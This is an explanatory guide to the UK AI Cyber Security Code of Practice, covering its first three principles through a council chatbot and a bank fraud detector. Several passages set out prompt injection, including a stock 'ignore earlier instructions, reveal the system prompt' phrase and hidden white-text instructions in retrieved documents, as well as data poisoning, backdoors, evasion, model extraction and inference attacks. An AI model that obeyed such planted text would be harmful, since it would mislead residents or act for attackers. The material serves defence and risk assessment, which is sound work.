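# The thirteen security principles of the UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

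## What the code is and how to read its provisions

The UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is a voluntary set of security requirements for organisations that build, adapt or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and published it on 31 January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from the decision to build it to the deletion of its data.

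DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code on the grounds that AI differs from other software in ways that affect security. A conventional program does what its source code specifies, so a reviewer can look for flaws there. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, and a language model also responds to the text it reads while in use. An attacker can therefore use the training data or the input text to compromise a system without changing its source code.

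The code grew out of guidelines on secure AI development that the NCSC published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. DSIT consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 replies, according to its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the overall plan (a voluntary code first, then a global standard with the same content), 80% agreed and 11% disagreed. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements immediately. DSIT kept the code voluntary and put its effort into the standard. It also added a thirteenth principle, on end of life, to the twelve in the draft.

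The code is voluntary, so no law obliges anyone to follow it. DSIT's *Cyber security codes of practice*, the page that explains these codes, describes them as a recommended baseline for areas where industry is not dealing with significant risks well enough, and as possible steps towards standards or regulation. A customer can still make the code binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. This would fit with provision 2.7, under which an organisation that works with an external provider should ensure that the provider adheres to the code. Data protection law applies whenever an AI system uses personal data, whether or not anyone follows the code.

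### What the code covers

The code covers all kinds of AI systems, including deep neural networks and generative AI. It also covers open-source models, though DSIT notes that some of the Developers' provisions fit them less well. The code is not intended for academics who create and test systems only for research and will never deploy them. This exemption depends on whether the system is deployed, so a university that puts a research prototype on its public website loses it.

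Vendors who offer or sell models and components but have no part in developing or deploying them, such as licence resellers, are also "not likely to be in scope". A company that sells a model it trained itself is a Developer, so this exception does not apply to it.

The code covers attacks on AI systems. It does not cover criminals' use of AI to write phishing emails, or the wider question of whether a model behaves safely when nobody is attacking it. DSIT left both to other parts of government. These areas overlap somewhat with the code, since limits on access and good logs also make a system harder to misuse.

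### The thirteen principles

The code groups its principles into five phases of a system's life. Its requirements and recommendations are set out in 72 numbered provisions, each listed under a principle. ETSI (2025), the European standards body that took over the text, gave the same total when it announced its own version.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
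| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design your AI system for security as well as functionality and performance | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to your AI system | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility for AI systems | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect your assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
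| | 6. Secure your infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure your supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document your data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication and processes associated with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations | 4 | 2 | 2 |
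| | 12. Monitor your system's behaviour | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Ensure proper data and model disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 72 | 49 | 23 |

The phases serve more to group the provisions than to show when each one applies. The code lists testing under development, for instance, but an organisation also has to test before it deploys. Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, so most of the work is due before anyone uses the system.

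### Who has to do what

Most provisions name the party responsible, and the code defines five groups.

- A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system.
- A System Operator embeds or deploys a model or system in its own infrastructure, or does so for other organisations under contract.
- A Data Custodian controls the permissions for, and the integrity of, the data that the system needs, or sets the policies for using that data.
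- An End-user is an employee or a UK consumer who uses the system.
- Affected Entities are people and technologies, such as apps and autonomous systems, that the AI system touches only indirectly.

The last definition describes Affected Entities as "not directly affected by AI systems", which fits poorly with their name, and the European version repeats the wording. The phrase has to mean "indirectly affected" for Principle 10 to make sense, since under that principle Developers and System Operators should help these entities after a security incident.

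The draft called the Data Custodian role "Data Controller". DSIT renamed it after respondents objected that "data controller" already has a fixed meaning in data protection law. The same party can hold both roles, but holding one does not imply holding the other.

One organisation can hold several roles. A business that creates a model and also deploys it is both a Developer and a System Operator, and has to meet the provisions for both. The code's table of typical cases makes this slightly less clear, because it lists an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a Developer only. It is safer to rely on the definition, under which anyone who deploys a system is a System Operator, even if they also hold other roles.

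### "Shall" and "should"

The code uses verbs the way technical standards do. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks something that is possible. The code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must meet every "shall" provision.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 only a "should". Four provisions (2.7, 3.1, 3.2 and 8.1) contain both, so each of their sentences has to be read separately. Under 8.1, Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of their system design, but only "should" make the documentation available to organisations further down the supply chain. A Developer that keeps the audit trail but doesn't share the documentation still meets the provision's requirements.

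All six supply-chain provisions are requirements, but only four of the fifteen provisions on human oversight, testing and monitoring contain a "shall". Good practice for AI is still unsettled in those three areas, which may be why DSIT set fewer requirements there, though DSIT does not explain the difference.

Counting verbs also makes the code look stricter than it is, because many requirements are qualified. Developers shall provide security patches "where possible" (11.1). They shall put "proportionate" protections around confidential training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model (5.4.2). Other requirements are firm but set no threshold. Developers and System Operators shall ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks (2.2), yet the code accepts in 3.4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies.

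*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post by DSIT official Hall, describes the European version's requirements as "clear, testable". That is true of some of them. An assessor can check in minutes whether a Developer has released cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file) for its model components (8.1.2). But to check 2.2, the assessor would first have to decide which attacks count and how often the system may fail.

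### The implementation guide

Respondents to the 2024 consultation asked for more help with putting the code into practice. DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and published it alongside the code. For each provision Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, gives example measures for four scenarios:

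- a chatbot that an organisation builds on an external provider's language model, with a large enterprise, a small retailer, a hospital and a local council as variants;
- a fraud detection system that a mid-size software company develops from an open-access model;
- a technology company that creates a new model for text, audio and images and sells access to it;
- a small organisation that develops or adapts an open-access language model for a special purpose, such as legal research or advice to farmers.

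The measures are examples, and an organisation can meet a provision in some other way. Sotiropoulos expects organisations to follow recommendations unless the type of model makes them inapplicable, which is stricter than the word "recommendation" suggests. It is not entirely clear whether he means only the "should" provisions or the whole code. Either way, a careful organisation will record why it did not follow a recommendation.

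He also defines "regularly", which would otherwise be a large loophole. The frequency depends on the risk and on how the system operates. It can mean continuous, daily or weekly action for high-risk uses, and quarterly or annual action for lower-risk ones. Two organisations can therefore review something "regularly" at very different intervals, if each can show a risk assessment that supports its choice.

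The guide does not include a method for verifying that an organisation conforms to a provision. Sotiropoulos leaves that to standards bodies, which write conformity assessments as separate documents, and to the assurance and certification sector.

### The European standard and the present status

DSIT always meant the code to become an international standard. It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the formal approval procedure that followed as a consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025.

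ETSI's 2025 standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, carries over all thirteen principles and their provisions almost word for word. ETSI numbers the principles within each phase, so the code's 8.1.2 becomes 5.2.4-1.2, under the fourth principle of the second phase. Most of the other changes concern the roles. ETSI adds that Developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act, and that System Operators can be "deployers", and also providers if they change the system. It extends System Operators' responsibilities to ongoing maintenance. It also removes the code's table of typical cases, including the line that exempts pure vendors.

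National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia moved early, and EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), its catalogue entry for the standard, gives 31 December 2025 as the start of validity and lists no related EU directive or regulation. ETSI presents EN 304 223 as supporting the AI Act's cyber security provisions, but a committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is developing the standards that will underpin the Act, so meeting EN 304 223 does not necessarily satisfy the Act.

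EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, as if it already existed, describing it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, however, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), an article from the technology trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development. In July 2026 it was not among the newest publications on ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*. That page shows only four documents, so the absence proves little, but no published text has surfaced elsewhere. Only the document's title and one-line purpose are public. Until it is published, a claim that a system complies with the code rests on the organisation's own evidence or on tests that an assessor has had to invent.

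DSIT had promised to update the code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions, and techUK expected the code's update "soon". In May 2026, the update log on the download page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed only the original publication of 31 January 2025. The delay matters little to readers while the texts are so close.

DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that the cyber security team behind the code moved in July 2026 to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which presumably inherits the promised update. Ministers seem to be focusing on legislation. The minister for AI told Parliament in October 2026 that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could better protect essential services against AI cyber risks, but he did not mention the code (Narayan, 2026,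 *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

### Two running examples

Two invented organisations, both adapted from Sotiropoulos's scenarios, will show what the provisions mean in practice.

A local council runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about planning applications. The council pays a supplier for API access to a language model that the council did not train. An API lets one program send requests to another. When a resident asks a question, the council's software searches the council's planning documents for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before any user input. The model uses all of this to write its answer. The chatbot can also book appointments with planning officers.

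The supplier is the Developer of the model. The council is also a Developer, because it created the system around the model, and it is the System Operator because it deploys that system. The council's records team is a Data Custodian because it decides which documents the chatbot may search, and so is the supplier for its own training data. Residents and planning officers are End-users. A neighbour is an Affected Entity if they never open the chatbot but miss a deadline because it gave someone else a wrong answer.

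A mid-size software company made the fraud detector by taking an open model that sorts inputs into categories and training it further on records of past payments. The company now hosts it as a service for banks. A bank sends the details of a payment and gets back a score for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The system uses only transaction data, not customers' personal characteristics.

The company is a Developer, because adapting a model is enough to qualify, and a System Operator, because it hosts the service under contract. Each bank is also a System Operator, because it embeds the scores in its payment systems. The banks are Data Custodians for the transactions they send, and the company is one for its training set. The End-users are the banks' fraud analysts. The Affected Entities are the account holders whose payments go through or stop.

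### The main attacks on AI systems

Data poisoning means planting malicious data in a training set to change what the model learns. Suppose fraudsters spend months making small payments of £19.99 at three in the morning and never dispute one. The banks label the payments as legitimate, the labels go into the company's next training set, and the retrained detector treats the pattern as safe. The fraudsters then follow the same pattern with stolen cards. Poisoning that makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger creates a backdoor, which ordinary tests will probably miss because the model behaves normally on everything else.

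An attacker can also tamper with the model itself through a supply-chain attack. The fraud company started from a downloaded file, so someone who swaps that file for an altered copy compromises the detector before the company begins its own work.

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the model will misclassify, without altering the model or breaking any other part of the system. In another illustrative case, a thief who finds that the detector flags a single transfer of £5,000 might send eleven smaller ones, spaced over two days, to accounts with an ordinary history.

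Prompt injection is the characteristic attack on language models. The system prompt, the resident's question and the council's documents all reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read. In a direct injection, a resident types a command to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the command in a document instead of typing it to the chatbot. For example, a developer submits a planning document with a line in white type that tells any AI system to describe the scheme as already approved. Weeks later, the search retrieves that passage for a resident, and the chatbot repeats the false claim. The harm grows with what the system can do. If the chatbot can cancel anyone's appointment, a hidden line can make it do so. Sotiropoulos calls a system's ability to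 act beyond its intended scope "excessive agency".

DSIT names indirect prompt injection in the code's introduction as one reason for having a code. None of the 72 provisions uses the term, and the glossary has no entry for it, so the general wording of provision 2.2 about adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs has to cover it.

The remaining attacks take information out of a model. In model extraction, a rival sends the fraud detector many made-up payments, records the scores and trains a copy on this data. The copy causes commercial loss and also helps with evasion, because a thief can privately test payments on it until one passes. Stealing the file of model weights also provides a copy, without the need for queries.

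Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer what its training data looked like. An attacker with access to the detector could adjust an invented payment step by step, keeping each change that raises the score, and end up with a fair picture of the fraud cases the company trained it on. Membership inference checks only whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If the detector gives a known payment a score of 0.99 and close variants only 0.80 (illustrative figures), the payment was probably among the training records. If those records are confirmed frauds, the attacker has learned that the account holder was once a victim.

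## Training staff and designing the system (Principles 1 and 2)

The five provisions of Principle 1 apply to System Operators, Developers and Data Custodians. Together they set out three levels of training: general awareness for all staff, training for specific roles, and technical training for the people who write the code.

### A training plan in three layers

Under 1.1, an organisation shall include AI security in its existing cyber security training, and shall review and update that content regularly. Under 1.2, it shall also require all staff to keep up with the latest AI-related threats and, where they exist, the proposed mitigations. Read literally, "all staff" covers a council's gardeners as well as its planning officers. The council couldn't leave the gardeners out, but a sensible one would give them a few minutes in the annual course and spend most of its effort on officers who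 deal with the chatbot.

For this general layer, Sotiropoulos suggests basic AI concepts, the main threats, the relevant regulations, and how to report a concern. Staff at an organisation with a chatbot should also learn about leaks of personal or confidential data, hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), and the danger of relying too much on the chatbot's answers. At the fraud company, training focuses on attacks on trained models, such as poisoning, evasion and model extraction. Much of the material is free and comes from the NCSC, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, including a top ten for applications built on language models.

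Provision 1.2.1 recommends sending updates through several channels, such as bulletins, newsletters and internal messaging. Sotiropoulos recommends that large organisations review their training material at least once a year. Small ones can keep a log of significant developments and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. A yearly review is not enough by itself, because Provision 1.1 also calls for updates when a substantial new threat emerges.

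The second layer comes from 1.1.1, under which training shall fit each person's role. Sotiropoulos gives examples for four groups:

- Engineers learn secure coding and the vulnerabilities specific to AI.
- Risk officers learn how to model threats to AI systems, how to mitigate them, and how to use a risk framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- IT operations staff learn to put security controls into a live system and keep them working.
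- Chief information security officers learn about governance, incident response and regulatory compliance.

He would also teach technical staff red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. His examples leave out the people who work with the system's output or its data. The provision covers staff in general, so the council should also teach its planning officers what a manipulated answer might look like, and its records team that a document from outside can contain instructions to the model.

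The third layer is training in secure coding and system design for AI, which organisations shall provide to "developers" (1.2.2). The word is lowercase here, so it probably means programmers rather than the Developer role. On that reading, a bank that only embeds the fraud scores in its payment system still has to train the programmers who embed them. Sotiropoulos accepts written coding standards, code reviews and mentoring as training, so small organisations don't need to buy a course.

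In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles a flaw they already know how to fix. He adds that many courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection, but some do not, so it is worth checking the syllabus before paying for one.

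### How many organisations do this

The best UK figures come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for it between August and December 2025. Of the businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Of these adopting or considering businesses, including those that had already adopted AI, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers, and 27% already had practices in place.

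The 24% is hard to interpret because the group includes businesses that were only considering AI, which have less reason to have security practices yet. The businesses with practices make up 24% of 31%, or about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would be only about 35% of adopters, so roughly two thirds or more of the businesses using AI reported no security practices for it.

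A DSIT survey found that 19% of businesses had held any cyber security training or awareness session in the previous year, ranging from 14% of those with fewer than ten employees to 84% of those with 250 or more. DSIT did not publish a figure for AI security training. Provision 1.1 assumes that an organisation already has a training programme to which it can add AI content, but most small businesses apparently don't. The survey excludes public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it has no data on councils.

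These figures count training sessions and don't show whether staff behave differently afterwards, which is what matters for security. Organisations can test this themselves, and 22% of businesses already do, for example with mock phishing emails. The council could put a harmless hidden instruction in a test document that makes the chatbot give planning officers a strange answer, then count how many officers report it.

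That exercise would also test provision 2.5.1, which recommends that organisations encourage employees to report security risks in AI systems. Reports matter more here than with most software because a manipulated language model may not crash or produce an error message, and an odd answer may be the only sign. Sotiropoulos suggests a reporting template for chatbot problems and a dedicated messaging channel. For the fraud company, he suggests training staff to notice bias and wrong classifications, letting them raise concerns anonymously, and telling them what happened to their reports.

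### Deciding whether to build

Provision 2.1 of Principle 2 requires a System Operator or Developer to carry out a "thorough assessment" as part of deciding whether to create an AI system. It must document the business problem, the AI security risks and the ways to mitigate them. If a council signs a contract for a system in March and writes the assessment in May, the assessment can't have been part of the decision.

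Sotiropoulos advises organisations to consider a simpler model first. For simple summaries, or for judging whether a message is positive or negative, an algorithm built for the task may be more appropriate than a large language model, which adds complexity and risk. If a fraud detector's decisions must be transparent, he prefers a gradient boosting model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, to a deep neural network, whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

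A program that only labels messages as positive or negative doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can make it choose the wrong label but can't make it do anything else. Gradient boosting removes less of the danger, since thieves can still evade or poison the model, but an analyst can more easily see what drove a score. The analyst therefore has a better chance of noticing if the model wrongly rates payments of £19.99 at three in the morning as safe.

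Suppose the council applies this advice to its chatbot. Many residents only want the status of an application or the deadline for objecting, which they can find by searching the planning register on an ordinary web page. A language model is more useful when someone asks whether their loft conversion needs permission and doesn't know the official terms. Booking an appointment takes a name, a date and a time, which a web form handles well. The assessment could therefore recommend a language model for explaining the rules and conventional software for everything else. In the running example, the council also lets the chatbot book appointments, perhaps because some residents struggle with forms. That is legitimate, but the council should record its reason, because much of the risk comes from the chatbot's ability to act.

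The security part of the assessment should cover the sensitivity and volume of the data, the connections to other systems and the complexity of the model. Risks to personal data go into a data protection impact assessment. A large organisation would do this within a formal risk framework, while a small team can describe its method on an internal wiki. Principle 3 covers scoring and ranking the risks.

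If a Data Custodian belongs to the Developer's own organisation, the Developer shall include them in internal discussions about the system's requirements and data needs (2.1.1). The fraud company must therefore involve its own data team, but 2.1.1 does not require it to include the banks, even though they are custodians of the transactions they send.

Provision 2.5 requires every Data Custodian, internal or external, to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of "the data it was trained on" and the controls protecting that data. This wording fits the fraud detector better than the chatbot, which searches the council's documents but wasn't trained on them. Sotiropoulos nevertheless applies 2.5 to chatbots and has the custodian review the use cases and access policies. This is surely right, because planning files can contain objectors' phone numbers and complaints about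 neighbours, and a chatbot can reveal these whether it learned them in training or retrieved them while answering.

### What it means to withstand an attack

Provision 2.2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs to produce errors or unintended outcomes. Prompt injection fits this definition, and a language model may be unable to meet the requirement to withstand it.

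David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type a command that the database will run. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

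There is no equivalent solution for current language models, because a model only takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give priority to genuine instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a separate program that looks for attacks. In David C's view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They make attacks harder but don't rule them out, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was.

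He hedges this conclusion, calling it "very possible". His argument is about current models, so it would not apply to a model that actually kept instructions and data separate. It also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. But even a low success rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 1,000 works and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 86% for 2,000 attempts. Someone with a simple script could send the council's chatbot that many messages in an afternoon, unless the council limits the rate.

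David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways. So although the implementation guide recommends input validation to prevent prompt injection, the council shouldn't treat it as the control that satisfies 2.2. Validation is still useful for other things, such as stripping invisible text out of documents.

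"Withstand" in provision 2.2 can be read as requiring the system to limit the harm a successful attack causes. If it meant that no attack ever succeeds, no organisation could honestly say that its language-model chatbot complies. The provision covers the whole AI system, including the conventional software around the model, and one of the things the system must withstand is its own failure, which it can only do by failing without causing serious harm. Sotiropoulos seems to read 2.2 this way too, since he notes that organisations won't always prevent breaches and have to plan for some level of compromise. On this reading, the council meets the requirement if an attacker who takes control of the model still can't do much damage.

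David C reaches the same conclusion on technical grounds. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair one, but he doubts that they can repair a language model, so he recommends using ordinary code outside the model to restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong tool, and the organisation would return to its assessment under 2.1.

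Under this reading, organisations can to some extent choose their own pass mark. The council can make its claim more meaningful by writing down, before any testing, which outcomes it will not accept, such as disclosing one resident's details to another.

A more serious limitation is that restricting a system's actions doesn't stop it from giving false information. If a hidden line makes the chatbot tell a resident that a scheme already has approval, the answer itself does the harm. The council could reduce this by using ordinary code to display the official status from the register next to the answer. The fraud detector has a similar problem, since it only produces a score. The banks can add fixed rules that don't depend on the model, such as a limit on total transfers to new payees over two days. This could catch the thief who splits £5,000 into eleven payments, even if the detector scores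 each one as safe.

### Least privilege for systems that act

Least privilege is the long-established rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. Provision 2.6 applies this rule to AI systems that interact with other systems or data sources. It requires Developers and System Operators to grant an AI system permissions on those other systems only "as required for functionality", and to assess the risks.

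The rule matters more for AI because nobody can fully predict what a model will do, and an attacker may be able to steer it. Sotiropoulos therefore wants the risk assessment to cover every state the model could be in, including ones that nobody designed or expected. He suggests listing every integration and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm the integrations could do, including when the model uses them in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. David C's simpler test is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

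The table applies this test to a first design of the council's chatbot. The tools and permissions are illustrative.

| Tool | Permission in the first design | What a hijacked model could do | Permission after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Read everything in the planning records system | Reveal objectors' phone numbers, unpublished drafts and complaints | Read published documents only |
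| Application status | Read and edit the case database | Mark an application as approved or change a deadline | Read the public register only |
| Appointments | Read and edit all officers' calendars | List who is meeting whom, cancel meetings, fill every free slot | See free slots and propose one booking, which the resident confirms on an ordinary web page |
| Email | Send any text to any address from the council's domain | Send residents convincing phishing emails | None; the booking software sends a standard confirmation |
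| Web access | Open any web address | Leak details from a conversation by adding them to a web address | None; no documented requirement needs it |

Suppose a planning document contains a hidden instruction for the model to cancel all of Thursday's appointments and email everyone affected a link to a fake payment page. If the injection works on the first design, the appointments are cancelled and the emails arrive from a genuine council address. After the cuts, the same injection can still take over the model, but the model can't cancel appointments or send emails, so the attempt only leaves a failed request in the log. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed requests like this can give early warning.

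Permission cuts only work if software outside the model enforces them. Telling the chatbot in its system prompt never to cancel other people's appointments doesn't remove its permission to do so, and a prompt injection might override the instruction.

Giving the chatbot the same permissions as the resident using it is also not enough. The resident is entitled to cancel their own appointment, but the hidden instruction comes from the property company that submitted the document, and the company has no such right. David C recommends that a language model's privileges drop to the level of whoever supplied the information it is processing, a rule that emerged from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the council followed this strictly, the chatbot could no longer book anything for a resident once it had retrieved an applicant's document. The confirmation page is a compromise.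 The model can propose a booking, but only the resident can make it. Some residents will click without reading, but the worst outcome then is an unwanted appointment.

An organisation can use the phrase "as required for functionality" to justify almost any permission if it describes the function broadly enough. Full access to the calendars looks necessary if the council's requirement is to "manage appointments", but not if it is to book one appointment for the resident in the conversation. The effect of 2.6 therefore depends on how precisely the organisation wrote its requirements under 2.1.

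Even an AI system with no tools can trigger actions in other systems. If a bank automatically freezes an account when its fraud detector's score passes a set threshold, anyone who can raise the score can get a customer's account frozen. Sotiropoulos recommends evaluating such side effects wherever a model's predictions drive an automated process. The bank could, for instance, respond to a high score by holding a single payment and leaving the account open.

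### Records an assessor could check

For Principle 1, an assessor would want to see dated versions of the training material with the reasons for each change, a list showing which roles take which modules, attendance records, and copies of the updates sent to staff. Because attendance records show only that people attended, results from an exercise like the one with the hidden instruction would be better evidence, though the code doesn't require or recommend them.

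For Principle 2, the council should be able to produce:

- the assessment under 2.1, with a date before the decision to build and a note of the simpler options it rejected;
- minutes showing that the records team took part, and the team's written approval of the documents and uses;
- a list of the attacks it considered, with a control and a test for each one, as Sotiropoulos recommends;
- a register of the chatbot's permissions, with the reason and the risk assessment for each.

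Principle 2 also requires an audit trail (2.3), which overlaps with Principle 8, and checks on outside components and providers (2.4 and 2.7), which overlap with Principle 7.

The permissions are the easiest part to verify independently. The assessor can compare the register with the live settings, then use the chatbot's login details to try to cancel an appointment without going through the model. If the booking system rejects the request, it will also reject the same request from a hijacked model. If the cancellation goes through, the council has not met 2.6, even if the chatbot behaves well in conversation.

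## Threat modelling and risk decisions (Principle 3)

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack happens, who could harm a system, at what point and how. The council does a small part of this when it asks what a hijacked chatbot could do with each of its tools. Principle 3 extends this to the whole system and adds a decision about every risk found.

Provision 3.1 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage the security risks to their systems. It recommends, but does not require, that threat modelling include regular reviews and cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Provision 3.1.1 requires organisations to carry out "the threat modelling and risk management process" whenever a setting changes. This is hard to do without an existing threat model, so in practice anyone who claims to follow the code needs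 one.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

Threat modelling usually starts with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the diagram's four basic elements: processes, data stores, the flows between them, and external entities (people or systems outside the one under study). A conventional diagram of the fraud detector would show a bank sending in a payment and getting a score back. Sotiropoulos would also include the company's development environment, because poisoning and tampering happen there. That adds the downloaded open model, the past transactions, the banks' fraud labels, the training run and the file of weights it produces. The council's diagram needs the supplier's model, the system prompt, the document store and the booking system.

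Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, where data from a less trusted source enters a part of the system that relies on it. With AI, these are easy to put in the wrong place. The planning documents sit on the council's own server, but applicants wrote many of them, so there is a boundary between the document store and the model. A bank sends the fraud company a "legitimate" label over a secure connection, but the label depends partly on whether anyone disputed the payment, and a fraudster decides that for their own accounts. Outputs also need a boundary wherever a bank's software acts on a score automatically.

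The team then lists the threats at each boundary, often using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Where labels enter the training set, the team should consider poisoning under "tampering". At the scoring API, it should consider model extraction and membership inference under "information disclosure". Evasion is harder to place because the thief only changes their own payment, without tampering with anything.

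After that, the team scores each threat and decides what to do about it. *Performing threat modelling*, from the Department for Education (DfE), gives three examples of treatment: redesign the system, add proportionate controls, or stop the risky activity. The team can also accept the risk. Whichever it chooses, it records the decision, who owns it and how much risk remains.

The Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling*, guidance for UK government services, says that cyber security specialists should do this work with input from the delivery team. A small company may not employ any specialists, but it can at least see what the result should look like from the Group's worked example for a grants service. The example includes a diagram of 14 threat events, a STRIDE table, mitigations and a risk register.

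### Choosing a catalogue of threats

STRIDE works on any system, but it relies on the team to know which AI attacks belong under each heading. To test how much this matters, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three published threat modelling methods, all meant to cover generative AI, to a real system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's 2025 top ten for language-model applications. Nine of the ten categories applied to the system.

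The method built on STRIDE did not identify prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four of the processes studied. None of the three found anything in five of the nine categories, including supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency. The study covered a single system, and the researchers used their own judgement to match findings to categories. Still, a team that faithfully follows a published AI threat-modelling method can miss a lot, so it makes sense to check the finished list of threats against a separate catalogue.

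MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS. It groups the techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and the other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. ATLAS is most useful for following an attack from beginning to end. For instance, an attacker might find out which open model the fraud company started with, build a copy and test payments on it.

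ATLAS tags many techniques as relevant to predictive, generative or agentic AI, so the fraud company can skip much of what concerns chatbots. It also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest label, "Feasible", as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The higher labels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized", and "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that users can now filter by this label and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A threat model should therefore record which release the team used.

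OWASP's top ten is a better starting point for the council because it is short and written for applications built on language models. The list changed in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection stayed first, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third and unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits on volume or cost) rose from tenth to sixth. The implementation guide still links to the older 2025 entries.

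The top ten suits the fraud detector less well because the detector doesn't take instructions. Sotiropoulos points the company to the OWASP AI Exchange instead, which pairs threats with controls and also covers attacks on predictive models.

Neither organisation's AI catalogue covers how a thief turns a fraudulent payment that the detector missed into money. For that, the company could use MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) introduced in April 2026. F3 has two tactics that ATT&CK lacks: positioning, which includes preparing accounts and manipulating data, and monetization. The months of harmless £19.99 payments that poison the detector are an example of positioning, and a bank's fraud analysts may recognise the pattern sooner than its security team would.

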